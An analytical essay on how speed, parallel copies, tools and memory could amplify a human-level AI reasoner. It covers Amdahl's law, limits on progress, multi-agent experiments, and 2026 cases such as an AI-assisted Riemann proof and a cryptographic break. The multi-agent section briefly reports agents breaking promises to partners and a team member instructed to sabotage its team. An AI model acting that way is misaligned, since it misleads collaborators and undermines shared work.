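With this formula, quadrupling labour alone raises progress only 2.1 times, while quadrupling both labour and computing power raises it four times. After allowing for extra experiments, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half. Tadepalli infers the extra computing power from Anthropic's incentives, so METR's 80% figure could be too high, but this argument doesn't prove that it is. If Tadepalli is right, faster thinking increased progress as much as it did because Anthropic also paid for more experiments.

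### Marginal returns and hard limits

An air force with no spare planes gains nothing by hiring another pilot. Amodei uses this example in *Machines of Loving Grace* to explain marginal returns, economists' term for the benefit of adding a little more of one thing while everything else stays the same. He proposes studying the "marginal returns to intelligence" in the same way, by asking what becomes scarce when intelligence is plentiful.

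Amodei lists five factors that may keep faster thinking from speeding up work in proportion. The work may depend on slow things in the outside world, such as cells and animals. Data may be missing, as in particle physics, where there are plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them. Some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict. People impose constraints through laws, habits and governments, and Amodei thinks regulation or misplaced fear has held back nuclear power, supersonic flight and even elevators. Finally, nothing can break the laws of physics.

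These constraints apply at least as strongly to a human-level reasoner as to the smarter system Amodei describes, because a human-level reasoner would be no better than a top expert at finding ways around them.

Genewein and colleagues list limits that would apply even to a superintelligence. The right-hand column applies each one to a human-level reasoner that becomes 100 times faster:

| Limit | What it means | What the extra speed changes |
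|---|---|---|
| Real time | Organisms, economies and the weather run at their own pace, and many of them are too complex to simulate precisely | The reasoner plans sooner but waits as long for results |
| Physical manipulation | Building things takes time, energy and materials, and some arrangements of matter are impossible | Designs are ready sooner, but construction takes as long |
| Ignorance | Measurements have limited precision, so prediction and control do too | Very little without new measurements |
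| Complexity | Some problems need an enormous amount of computation | Slightly larger problems come within reach |
| Logic | Some true statements have no proof in a given formal system, and no program can answer certain questions about all other programs | Nothing |
| Fundamental physics | Nothing travels faster than light, and computation needs a minimum of energy | Nothing, since these laws also limit how fast the reasoner can run |

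Only the first two limits make the reasoner wait. The others can leave it stuck however long it works.

Imprecise measurements limit how far ahead we can forecast the weather. If small errors in a forecast double every two days, measurements 1,000 times more precise would extend the forecast by only about 20 days, because the errors would take about ten more doublings to become as large as before. Thinking faster about the old measurements would not extend the forecast.

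Extra speed also adds little to exhaustive search, because each additional yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations. If a computer has just enough time to try every combination of 50 choices, one 100 times faster could handle 56 in the same time. Genewein and colleagues caution that such limits often describe the worst case, and that approximate methods can do far better in practice. They also say that their list of limits does not settle whether a superintelligence could, for example, cure ageing.

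### Fewer and better experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the work stays the same and only the thinking gets faster. A fast reasoner could instead use its extra time to redesign the work. Amodei expects slow experiments and institutions to severely limit AI at first, but thinks it will increasingly find ways around them. It might use cells in a dish to learn what used to require live animals, help build a larger particle accelerator, or improve how hospitals run trials.

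An example shows how much time a good experimental design can save. A laboratory has 1,000 compounds, exactly one of which kills a certain bacterium. Each test takes a week, and the laboratory has ten dishes. If it tests one compound in each dish, it will need about 50 weeks on average to find the right one.

But the laboratory could put several compounds in the same dish. It numbers the compounds from 1 to 1,000 and writes each number in binary, as ten zeros and ones. Each dish stands for one of the ten positions and receives every compound with a one in that position. After a week, the dishes in which the bacteria died show where the ones are in the working compound's number, which identifies the compound. The laboratory has found it with the same ten dishes in one week instead of about 50.

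More thinking could not shorten the wait to less than a week, because the bacteria take that long to respond. The laboratory would also need more than nine dishes, because nine can show only 512 different patterns. The method would fail if several compounds worked or if they interfered with one another, as often happens in real biology.

A person could think of this design too, but the fast reasoner has time to look for such a design before every experiment. At 100 times human speed, it could do nearly two years of thinking during each one-week test. It could reanalyse old data, write simulations and plan its next step for each possible result. But the second year of planning would probably be worth much less than the first week, since an expert soon runs out of things to learn from the same data.

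Simulation can remove some waits altogether, but only where the model of the world is precise enough. Genewein and colleagues note that large simulations also take time. AI researchers already reduce the computing they need by training small models, measuring how performance improves with size, and using the trend to predict how a larger model will do. These trends have been very reliable over limited ranges, so researchers can drop many bad ideas without testing them at full scale.

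There is some evidence that faster AI researchers change how they work. Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as between 2021 and 2024. Kwa assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding. If each piece of research still needed the same mix of coding and other work, even instant coding could at most double the amount of research, and so the amount of code. Since the amount of code rose eightfold, the mix must have changed.

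More code does not necessarily mean more useful research. AI may write longer programs to do the same job, and people may ask it for programs they would never have bothered to write themselves. A commenter on Kwa's post described testing more product ideas than before and finding good ones about as often.

Kwa estimated that researchers worked about 2.8 (√8) times faster, assuming that the new code was as good as the old and that AI helped with nothing else. With Greenblatt's formula, that would make research as a whole about 1.8 times faster. Kwa considers 2.5 a reasonable central estimate for the researchers' speedup, but some colleagues at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion.

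How much redesign can help depends on how well extra thinking can replace experiments. The next table compares two extreme cases for a project in which thinking and experiments start out equally important. The middle column uses Amdahl's law, with half the time spent thinking. The last column uses Cotra's square-root formula, in which extra thinking partly makes up for a shortage of experiments.

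| Speed of thinking | Progress if the work stays the same | Progress if thinking can partly replace experiments |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times |
| 100 times | 2.0 times | 10 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 32 times |

The choice of formula changes the result by less than a factor of two at 10 times human speed, but by a factor of 16 at 1,000 times. The available evidence comes from the lower end of this range. The square-root formula must break down eventually, because it implies that enough thinking could make up for almost any shortage of experiments. When two theories agree with every observation so far, choosing between them requires a new observation.

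AI research is probably closer to the last column than medicine is, because small experiments can often replace large ones. Doctors can sometimes shorten a trial by measuring an early sign, such as a change in a blood test, instead of waiting to see who recovers. But someone first has to show that the early sign predicts recovery, which usually means following patients for years. Regulators and patients also need time to trust and accept the new method.

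A fast reasoner could still help medicine by choosing better drugs to test. If one in ten drugs that enter human trials succeeds, companies need ten attempts on average for each approval. If more careful work beforehand raised the success rate to one in five, they would need five, though each trial would take as long as before.

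## Many copies: using the same hardware for numbers instead of speed

When a fast reasoner spends most of its time waiting, its owner may do better to run many slower copies. Ten copies can wait for ten different experiments at once, and each token they write costs far less.

### What an operator gives up

Erdil also built a fuller model of AI hardware, which allows for limited bandwidth between chips and for a small model that drafts tokens. It puts rough prices on the choice. To run Llama 3 70B as fast as possible, an operator would use 24 H100 chips on a single text. A setup that balances speed against cost would use seven chips to write 136 texts at once. Scaled up to the same 24 chips, the two options look like this:

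| | One fast copy | Many slower copies |
|---|---|---|
| Number of copies | 1 | About 466 |
| Tokens per second, each | 189 | 107 |
| Tokens per second, total | 189 | About 50,000 |
| Cost per million tokens | About $71 | $0.27 |

An operator who runs 466 slower copies instead of one fast copy gives up 43% of the speed but gets 264 times as much output. If a job can't be split at all, the fast copy finishes it in 57% of the time a slower one needs. If it splits perfectly into 466 parts, the team finishes it 264 times as fast as the single fast copy. By Amdahl's law, the team finishes first once about 44% of the work can be split, not counting the time the copies spend coordinating.

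Computing power limits how many copies can usefully share a set of chips. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* modelled a rack of 72 newer Nvidia chips running Kimi K2.6, an open model. With about 8,000 tokens of context per user, total output rose until the rack served about 870 users at once. After that, each new user only slowed down the rest. With 25,000 tokens per user, the limit fell to 130 users.

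They also estimated that all the chips of this generation that existed at the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second with this model, depending on context length. At 50 tokens per second each, that is 10 million to 400 million copies. Amodei's millions of instances are therefore feasible for a model of this size, though the leading models are probably larger. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective computing power kept growing tenfold a year for a decade, there could be ten billion copies for every one running today.

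### Splitting, retrying and checking

Copies can divide a job between them, all try the same problem, or check one another's work.

Dividing a job works well when the parts don't depend on each other, as when 100 copies each read one company's accounts. But the job isn't finished until the slowest copy finishes. If each copy has a 1% chance of getting stuck, there is a 63% chance that at least one of the 100 will. Engineers call copies that finish late stragglers. In *Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* (2026), Elizabeth Mieczkowski and colleagues list stragglers among the problems that teams of models share with networks of ordinary computers.

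For repeated tries, suppose that each one has a chance *p* of success and that the tries are independent. The chance that at least one of *n* tries succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try has a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 300 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. In general, it takes about 3 ÷ *p* tries to reach 95%, where *p* is the chance of success per try, so a problem that a copy solves once in 10,000 tries needs about 30,000. On Erdil's 24 chips, 300 slower copies could all try at once, while the single fast copy would take about 170 times as long to make 300 tries one after another.

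Someone or something still has to recognise the right answer. In mathematics, a proof checker can do that. Where there is no checker, the copies can vote, but voting helps only if the typical copy is right. When 101 independent copies vote on a yes-or-no question, the majority is right about 98% of the time if each copy has a 60% chance of being right, but only about 2% of the time if each has a 40% chance.

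Today's agents may be better at checking work than at having new ideas. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 agents for twelve weeks. The agents wrote studies, mostly about small language models, and reviewed each other's work. In the first laboratory to take part, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. Maier concludes that the agents were reliable checkers when they ran the code, but had few new ideas.

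### Why copies fail together

Copies of one model have the same weights, so they have the same gaps in their knowledge and tend to make the same mistakes. They differ only in what they have read since training and in the randomness of how they choose tokens.

Suppose a model has a blind spot that makes half of all hard problems impossible for it, and it has a 2% chance per try on the other half. Its average chance per try is 1%. If it had that chance on every problem, 300 independent tries at each would solve about 95% of them. With the blind spot, they solve only about 50%, which is nearly all of the problems the model can solve. A problem that remains unsolved after 300 tries is almost certainly one of the impossible ones, and another 3,000 tries would be a waste of money. The operator would do better to try a different model or give the copies new information.

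Letting copies talk can make them even more alike. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment in which 1,000 agents chose between two meaningless options. They drifted into agreement, though nobody asked them to agree or rewarded them for it. If the same happened on a question with a right answer, 1,000 votes might carry little more information than a few.

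### Experiments on teams of agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is the broadest comparison of teams with single agents. It covers nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task. Each model worked as a single agent and in four kinds of team: agents working separately, agents under a coordinator, agents debating as equals, and a mixture of the last two. A team could take no more steps in total than the single agent, so each member had fewer.

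| Task | Single agent's score | Worst team, relative to single agent | Best team, relative to single agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting items in Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

Across all the tasks and teams, the average change was −0.3%. The financial questions split naturally, so one agent could read regulatory news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting a wall in Minecraft, by contrast, takes three short steps in a fixed order. Only the third agent in the coordinated team did necessary work. One of the others looked up the recipe, and the other checked the inventory, which every agent could already see.

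Depending on the design, the teams used 1.6 to 6.2 times as many tokens as a single agent. Kim and colleagues also found that teams tended to do worse once a single agent could solve more than about 45% of the tasks, since there was less left to gain. But this doesn't always hold. On a test of finding obscure facts online, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 84.3% alone and 88.5% as a team, according to Steel.dev's *BrowseComp* leaderboard. The team had about a quarter fewer failures, though it may well have used more computing power.

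The agents that worked separately did worst on Minecraft, web research and software. This result is weak evidence about how well repeated tries work with a good checker, because the system joined the agents' answers together without comparing them.

Two agents can even do worse than one when they have to change the same thing. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu et al., 2026) gave pairs of agents 652 programming tasks. Each agent had to add a different feature to the same program, working in its own workspace, and could message its partner at any time. The features were compatible but often affected the same lines of code. Pairs running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded about 25% of the time, roughly half as often as one agent building both features. Messaging reduced clashes in the code but didn't raise the success rate. Many messages were vague, late or wrong, and agents broke promises to their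 partners.

Larger teams have more relationships to manage. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and 100 form 4,950. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, a 2026 paper on software teams, cites several studies in which gains levelled off or reversed as teams grew. Researchers have blamed repeated work, too little variety and coordination overhead.

Teams also make poor use of their best members. Pappu, El and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back*, had four models discuss each question for four rounds and then vote. The teams scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member, so a team whose best member scored 80 alone would score between 47 and 75. Telling the team who the expert was did not close the gap. The models tended to compromise between the expert's view and everyone else's, and larger teams did worse. Human teams, by contrast, usually match their expert once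 they know who it is. Because the models compromised, a member told to sabotage the team did little harm.

Most of these experiments used models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models have done better when they could share partial results. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) gave agents a shared folder and no fixed roles. On ARC-AGI-3, a team did about as well as four times as many agents working separately, and the advantage grew with team size. But these agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, and even the best team solved only about 8% of the tasks.

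A simple example shows why sharing can help so much. Suppose a puzzle needs two discoveries, one after the other, and each agent has a 10% chance of making each. An agent working alone has a 1% chance of making both, so 30 separate agents have a 26% chance that one of them solves the puzzle. If the agents share the first discovery as soon as someone makes it, all 30 can work on the second, and the chance rises to

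(1 − 0.9³⁰)² ≈ 92%.

It would take about 250 separate agents to do as well as the team. But the team has to recognise the first discovery as progress, which isn't possible with every problem. Park and colleagues found that separate agents could do better when there was no clear measure of progress or when computing power was limited.

Four copies of GPT-5.6 Sol working together beat the best human result in a contest to write the smallest program that recognises handwritten digits, a task where progress was easy to measure. Their program was 1,957 bytes, compared with 2,461 for the best human program and 3,160 for the best program from four copies working separately.

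Formal mathematics also suits large teams. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Martin (2026) reports that 1,000 agents with a shared database reproduced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Such a proof consists of many smaller results. Once a proof checker has accepted one, every other agent can use it without trusting its author or exchanging messages.

### Kasparov against the World

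In 1999 Garry Kasparov, the world's highest-rated chess player, played a game over the internet against anyone who wanted to join. More than 50,000 people from over 75 countries took part as the World Team. They had a day for each move and chose it by vote, after four strong teenage players had published recommendations. Kasparov won after 62 moves and four months, and said he had never put as much effort into any other game.

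Numbers and voting can't be the whole explanation, because another former champion, Anatoly Karpov, had easily beaten an internet team in 1996. In *Kasparov versus the World*, Michael Nielsen gives much of the credit to one of the advisers, 15-year-old Irina Krush. She read the team's forum, wrote to stronger players, and kept a public tree of possible moves with the best arguments for and against each, which saved people from repeating each other's analysis. From move 10 to move 50, the team followed her recommendation every time.

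Krush's rating was 300 to 400 points below Kasparov's. By the usual formula, a player 350 points weaker can expect to score about 12% of the points. But computer analysis after the game showed that the World Team could still have drawn after its 50th move. On move 54, the team failed to recognise that a move suggested by another adviser, Étienne Bacrot, would have held the draw, and chose Krush's losing suggestion instead.

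A tournament player who commented on Nielsen's essay gave the crowd less credit. With a day per move, anyone could consult opening books and try out moves on a real board, which took away much of Kasparov's usual advantage. The commenter thought that Krush and a grandmaster, Alexander Khalifman, had done most of the work, and that three grandmasters consulting each other at that pace would be favourites against Kasparov. Nielsen replied that Krush had drawn on ideas from a large number of people.

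Kasparov also had help from advisers and chess programs, and he read the World Team's public discussion. Nobody replayed the game with a smaller team or less time, so it is hard to separate the effect of the team's size from the effect of long thought. The team was far more varied than copies of one model would be.

### What human teams cannot do

A company that wants 100 people with six months' experience has to pay for 50 years of learning. An AI operator can give one copy the experience and then duplicate that copy, along with its notes and the contents of its context window. For a model built like Llama 3 70B, 100,000 tokens of context take up about 33 gigabytes. Erdil uses a figure of 50 gigabytes per second for network links between groups of H100s, and a link that fast could send the context in less than a second.

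Operators can also copy an agent in the middle of a job. Once it has understood a large program, 100 copies can each try a different repair from that point, and an operator can discard the failures and return to the saved version. Copying can also avoid the problem that Pappu and colleagues found. If one agent has learned a job better than the others, it doesn't have to persuade them, because the operator can replace them with copies of it.

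AI developers already pool the experience of many copies of a model during training. Each copy works through different examples and calculates how its weights should change. The system then averages these changes and applies the result to every copy. If 1,000 copies each work through 1,000 examples, all of them learn from a million. A surgeon can describe an operation to a colleague but can't transfer the skill directly.

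After release, a model's weights usually stay fixed, so its copies have to share what they learn through notes. If 1,000 copies each write 1,000 tokens of notes an hour, they produce a million tokens an hour, enough to fill the context window of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy therefore has to search the notes instead of reading them all, and it may miss a note it needs.

Copies of an AI worker have the same misunderstandings, and the more experience they share, the less their attempts differ. To catch mistakes, an operator may therefore need to keep some copies from seeing the others' notes, or have a different model check the work.

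## What assembled systems have done so far in mathematics, code-breaking and paid work

During 2026, AI systems that had vast memories, used software tools and ran as many copies solved problems that experts had failed to solve for years. Such a success may come from recalling published results, checking each step, making a huge number of attempts, getting guidance from a person, or having a new idea. Memory, tools and speed should provide the first three. A new idea is harder to interpret because it may mean that the model reasoned better than any human expert would have.

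### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. Bernhard Riemann posed the problem, which concerns how evenly the prime numbers are spread, in 1859, and it became the most famous open question in mathematics. A standard formula estimates how many primes lie below a given number. For a trillion it gives 37,607,950,281, which is 38,263 too many. The hypothesis implies that the error at a trillion can't exceed about 1.1 million, and that the error grows hardly any faster than the square root of the number. Riemann conjectured that, apart from some trivial cases, all the points where the zeta function, which encodes the primes, equals zero lie on a single line.

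*The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide, divides the argument into three parts:

1. A certain weighted sum over the primes up to *x* stays below roughly √*x* throughout some very long ranges of numbers, which can start as far out as one likes.
2. A zero to the right of the line would push the sum above that limit somewhere in those ranges, so there is no such zero.
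3. The zeros are symmetrical about the line, so there are none to the left of it either.

Nearly all the difficulty is in the first part. Maier (2026) explains in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that this part descends from a method Stepanov used to prove a similar statement about curves over finite number systems. Stepanov counted points with polynomials. A polynomial of degree 100 has at most 100 roots, counting repeated roots separately, so the more often each root repeats, the fewer distinct roots there can be. If someone can build one with a fivefold root at every point they want to count, there can be at most 20 such points.

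Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of a repeated root. The proof imitates one with a chain of theta lifts, established operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another. A sum over the first *x* numbers needs about √*x* lifts, or about a million for the first trillion numbers.

### What went into the proof

Recall clearly mattered in the Riemann proof, which draws on many fields of mathematics. Zador's *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* compares five proofs written in Lean, two found with AI and three by people, and sorts their files into 35 fields. The steps of the Riemann proof cover the equivalent of 12 fields, and 29% of the links between steps join two different fields, both the highest figures of the five. Zador is not a mathematician and sorted the files automatically, mostly by their names, so the figures are rough. But Alpöge also says he has not yet mastered large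 parts of the argument, and few specialists could have applied so many fields to one problem.

Checking made it possible to trust an argument of this size. Volunteers counted about 819,000 theorems and lemmas in the 17 million lines of Lean. If each had an independent one-in-a-million chance of being wrong, the chance that all of them were right would be 44%. At one in 10,000, it would be almost zero. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports running every file through Lean's kernel, and the final theorems and everything they depend on through a second, independently written kernel. Neither found an error. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two separate tools also confirmed that Alpöge's theorem is exactly the statement experts had already vetted for Lean's library.

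Alpöge and Claude produced about 400,000 lines of Lean code a day, if all of it dates from the six weeks in Alpöge's timeline. In *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, Williams (2026) thinks the total probably exceeds all the Lean code that people have ever written. A prose version was more than 250,000 pages long, and Alpöge decided not to publish it.

Much of the original was unnecessary. Five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a version that proves the same theorems in 76,000 lines, less than 1/200 of the original length. At a minute per line, reading the original would take one person working full time about 136 years, and the shorter version about seven months. Rubinstein also checked the shorter version, and six kernels accepted it.

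The contribution of Alpöge's guidance is harder to judge. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes his announcement at length. In it, Alpöge says he chose to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting, and then guided Claude to the right analogue of that setting. After that, he writes, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". He says the earlier ideas led "us" to consider chains of theta lifts, and credits Claude with suggesting how long the chain should be.

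An earlier attempt offers a rough comparison. Howlett reports in *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* that Claude failed to prove the hypothesis in August but made progress on a related question, showing that more than 67.25% of the zeros lie on the line. The best published result six years earlier had been just over five twelfths, or 42%. Alpöge's guidance may explain why Claude did better in the autumn, but there are other possible explanations. His timeline begins on 6 October with a new use of Stepanov's method, which OpenAI had just announced and Claude did not have in August. The model may also have changed.

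### Was there a new idea?

In March 2026 the mathematician Terence Tao told Dwarkesh Patel that the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need either a new type of mathematics or a new connection between areas that nobody had connected. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far seen no sign that the proof required a new type of mathematics. The chain of theta lifts looks more like a new connection, since mathematicians already had both theta lifts and Stepanov's method. Swanson's link between fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome was a similar kind of connection, though far easier to follow once he had made it.

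Alpöge expected the length of the chain to "make fellow mathematicians fall out of their chairs", but he added, "And yet, what else could it be?" This suggests that the step was surprising in advance but natural in hindsight. Human experts have ideas like that too, so the step doesn't show that Claude's reasoning was beyond them.

Nobody can yet explain the whole proof, so it is hard to count the new ideas in it. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard, a leading figure in formal mathematics: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Rubinstein's 265-page guide, written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove. Williams thinks nobody can yet say whether the proof contains ideas that mathematicians can use elsewhere.

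The August result went through the same stages faster. Three weeks after it appeared, the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics advertised a talk that would present a shorter and conceptually simpler proof. The advertisement described Claude's argument as intricate and its main mechanism as "not transparent". If someone finds a similarly simplified version of the Riemann proof, specialists will be able to see which steps would have surprised them.

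People might also have proved the hypothesis without AI. Alessandro Maria Masullo has a draft of more than 900 pages, written without AI help, that takes a different route. According to Mowshowitz, Masullo says the draft is far from ready and has many problems. If it can be repaired, human reasoning was enough to prove this theorem, though a team working with Claude proved it first.

### Breaking HAWK

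A digital signature shows who sent a message. The sender signs with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but should not be able to forge one. The designers of the HAWK signature scheme built it to resist quantum computers and proposed it as a US standard. It had survived two years of expert review. Then, in July 2026, Anthropic announced in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* that Claude Mythos Preview and one researcher had found an attack that effectively halves the strength of HAWK's keys. Nobody had deployed HAWK yet, and its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

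Cryptographers usually measure strength in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work of an attack. Breaking a 128-bit key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps, which would take 10¹⁹ years on a computer that does a trillion steps per second. The same computer could break a 64-bit key in about seven months.

The model took 60 hours and cost about $100,000. A single chain of thought at 54 tokens per second, a typical speed for a large model, produces about 12 million tokens in that time. Even at $100 per million tokens, that would cost only about $1,200. Nearly all the money must have gone to something else, probably running many copies at once and repeatedly reading long contexts.

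The total amount of work may therefore be larger than it seems. If 80 copies each worked ten times as fast as an expert for 60 hours, they would do 48,000 hours of work, or about 23 years of work for one expert. The reviewers had two years, but HAWK was one of 14 schemes in the second round of the competition, and they had other jobs. Their combined work on it may well have come to less than 23 years. If so, a human-level reasoner with enough copies could have found the attack by spending more working hours on it than anyone else had.

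That explanation depends on invented figures for copies and speed, and the model may instead have produced an idea that no reviewer would ever have had. The model's work was also easy to check, because a program can test whether many different attacks recover the secret from scaled-down keys.

### Translating Bun

Bun is software that runs programs written in JavaScript. Genewein and colleagues, citing its creator, Jarred Sumner, describe an AI-driven port of Bun's 500,000 lines of code from one programming language, Zig, to another, Rust, in under two weeks. If a line contains about ten words, a person typing 40 words a minute would need a full working year just to type that code.

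This is the clearest case of a result that came mostly from equipment. The old program already specified what the new one had to do, so the job needed few new ideas. Programmers can run both versions on the same input and compare the results. Rust's compiler, which turns the code into a form a computer can run, also rejects many common mistakes before the program starts. Copies of the AI can translate different files at the same time, although they have to agree on how the files fit together.

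A good programmer who knew both languages could have translated any one of the files, but translating all of them would have taken a team many months, and few companies would have paid for it. Sumner's guidance may also have mattered a lot, since he knew the original better than anyone.

### Elliptic curves and an old technique

The search for unusual elliptic curves shows what volume can achieve without a new method. One such curve has the equation

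*y*² = *x*³ + 17

The curve y² = x³ + 17 passes through the points (−2, 3) and (−1, 4). A straight line through them meets the curve again at (4, 9), since 81 = 64 + 17. Repeating this step and reflecting points in the horizontal axis produces more and more points whose coordinates are whole numbers or fractions. Two starting points are enough to generate all such points, so mathematicians say the curve has rank 2. Most curves have a low rank, and nobody knows whether there is an upper limit.

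In 2006 the mathematician Noam Elkies introduced a technique for finding curves of high rank and used it to find one of rank at least 28. The record did not rise again until 2024, when it reached 29. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (November 2026) reports that AI-assisted searches, still using Elkies's technique, raised it to at least 32 between August and November 2026.

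Searching many curves works well here because success is easy to check. Anyone who finds a curve of rank at least 32 can publish the equation with 32 independent points, and a computer can verify them quickly. But no number of such curves can settle whether ranks have a limit, because a search can't show whether a higher rank remains to be found. Settling that will require proving a general theorem, which a faster search with the 2006 technique will not do.

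### How many problems AI has solved, and how many it has tried

Individual successes are weak evidence of how often AI systems succeed. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), the LessWrong author djbinder ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been solved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That is more than were solved from 1992 to 2025, when the most in any year was four. The recent rate is at least 68 times the average over those 34 years.

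In 2025, an AI system found published solutions to Erdős problems, and an executive announced them as new. A similar mistake is unlikely to explain these figures. A solution can go unnoticed for decades if the problem is obscure, but this is unlikely for a problem that papers mention constantly.

AI systems have proved theorems as well as refuting conjectures. Among the top 300 problems, djbinder found that counterexamples made up a fifth of AI results, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade, though the difference may be chance. Many mathematicians had suspected that AI was mainly good at finding counterexamples. A single odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors, for instance, would refute the old conjecture that there are none, and a system could find it by trying many candidates and confirm it with a short program. djbinder's figures don't show how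 much the proofs owe to new ideas, because a system can also find a proof by trying thousands of combinations of known methods and keeping the one that Lean accepts.

Knowing how many attempts failed would help to separate the two, but developers mostly announce successes. In August 2026 OpenAI presented solutions to ten open problems. According to *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the tokens needed to find all ten would have cost about $2,000 at an existing model's prices, or $200 per problem. People then worked with the model to turn the arguments into papers.

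In a discussion at Understanding AI, one participant guessed that OpenAI had solved at most 1% to 5% of the conjectures it tried. If so, its ten successes came from at least 200 to 1,000 problems. At $200 per problem, the effort would have cost $40,000 to $200,000, and probably more, since failed attempts may run until the budget runs out. Even then, each solution would have cost no more than a few months of a mathematician's salary.

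A low success rate at one time is a poor guide to later results. OpenAI had also tried and failed to solve the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. By the end of November, AI systems had helped to solve two of them, the Riemann hypothesis and a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

### Freelance work

Mathematics suits an assembled system unusually well, because mathematicians write almost everything down and proof-checking software can confirm that a proof is correct. The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on jobs that lack these advantages. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, using projects that freelancers had already completed for paying clients, including architectural drawings, animations and small computer games. The average project had taken a freelancer about 29 hours. The agent gets the same instructions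 and files, and human judges decide whether its work is at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best agent in 2025 passed 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 passed 41.3%, and that its Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each passed about 21%.

A second professional would not score 100% either. If two equally good freelancers did every project and the judges never declared a tie, each would beat the other half the time and score 50%. Ties count as passes, so they would raise that figure. Fable 5.2, at 41.3%, is still below an ordinary professional, but the gap is smaller than the gap between 41.3% and 100%.

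Memory, tools and speed help less with freelance projects than with mathematics. An agent can recall every file format and design rule it has read about, but the client's idea of the finished work isn't in its memory. It can make 20 versions of an animation in the time a freelancer takes to make one, but it has no reliable way to check which is best. GPT-6 Astra scored almost 100% on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 once its harness preserved its reasoning. It still failed nearly four in five of the freelance projects, and more speed would not fix most of those failures.

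Anthropic probably gave both Claude models the same tools. If so, Fable 5.2 scored twice as high as Opus 5.5 mainly because it was a better model.

### Why the cases don't measure the equipment

These models may reason better than the best people in some areas, but they reason worse than ordinary professionals in others. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, thinks AI has now overtaken humans in arguably the hardest kind of thinking. If that is right, the Riemann proof makes memory, tools and speed look more useful to a human-level reasoner than they would be. The freelance results make them look less useful, because the thought experiment assumes a reasoner as good as a top professional, who would presumably match most freelancers without these additions.

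Williams suggests that the ability to solve such problems may not extend far beyond mathematics and programming, so a system could prove the hardest theorems and still struggle to plan a wedding. Reasoning in one case is therefore not a safe measure of reasoning in another.

Researchers usually separate the parts of a system with an *ablation*, an experiment that removes one part at a time and measures what is lost. Simply removing parts can mislead, though, because some of them work only together. Take a reasoner that has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt. The table gives the chance that it ends up with the right answer, assuming that without a checker it has to pick one of its attempts at random:

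| | One attempt | 300 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| No checker | 1% | 1% |
| Perfect checker | 1% | 95% |

Removing either the checker or the extra attempts from the full system lowers its performance by 94 percentage points. Adding only one of them to the bare reasoner gains nothing. The 95% therefore can't be divided between checking and extra attempts, and a useful ablation would have to test combinations of parts as well as single ones.

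A test of this idea would also have to keep the reasoning at human level. Comparing a model with and without its tools can't ensure that. Researchers could collect decision points from real projects, such as when a mathematician has to choose which lemma to try next. They would give top experts and several models the same information and ask each for the next step. Judges who didn't know which answers came from people would rate them. The researchers would then pick a model whose answers were about as good as the experts', even if stronger models were available.

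Researchers would give that model problems that people had solved only after its training ended, without access to anything published since. They would know that each problem had a solution and that the model could not simply remember it. They would run the model with and without a search engine, a note store, a checker, extra attempts and a human guide. If it solved many problems that experts had long failed to solve, its success would be due mostly to the equipment, because its reasoning was no better than the experts'.

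Knowledge in the weights is the hardest part to remove. Li found that factual knowledge needs large models, while reasoning fits into ever smaller ones, which suggests a way around this. Researchers could take a large and a small model that choose equally good next steps when given all the relevant facts, then compare them without those facts. Any difference in performance would mostly reflect how much knowledge each model has in its weights.

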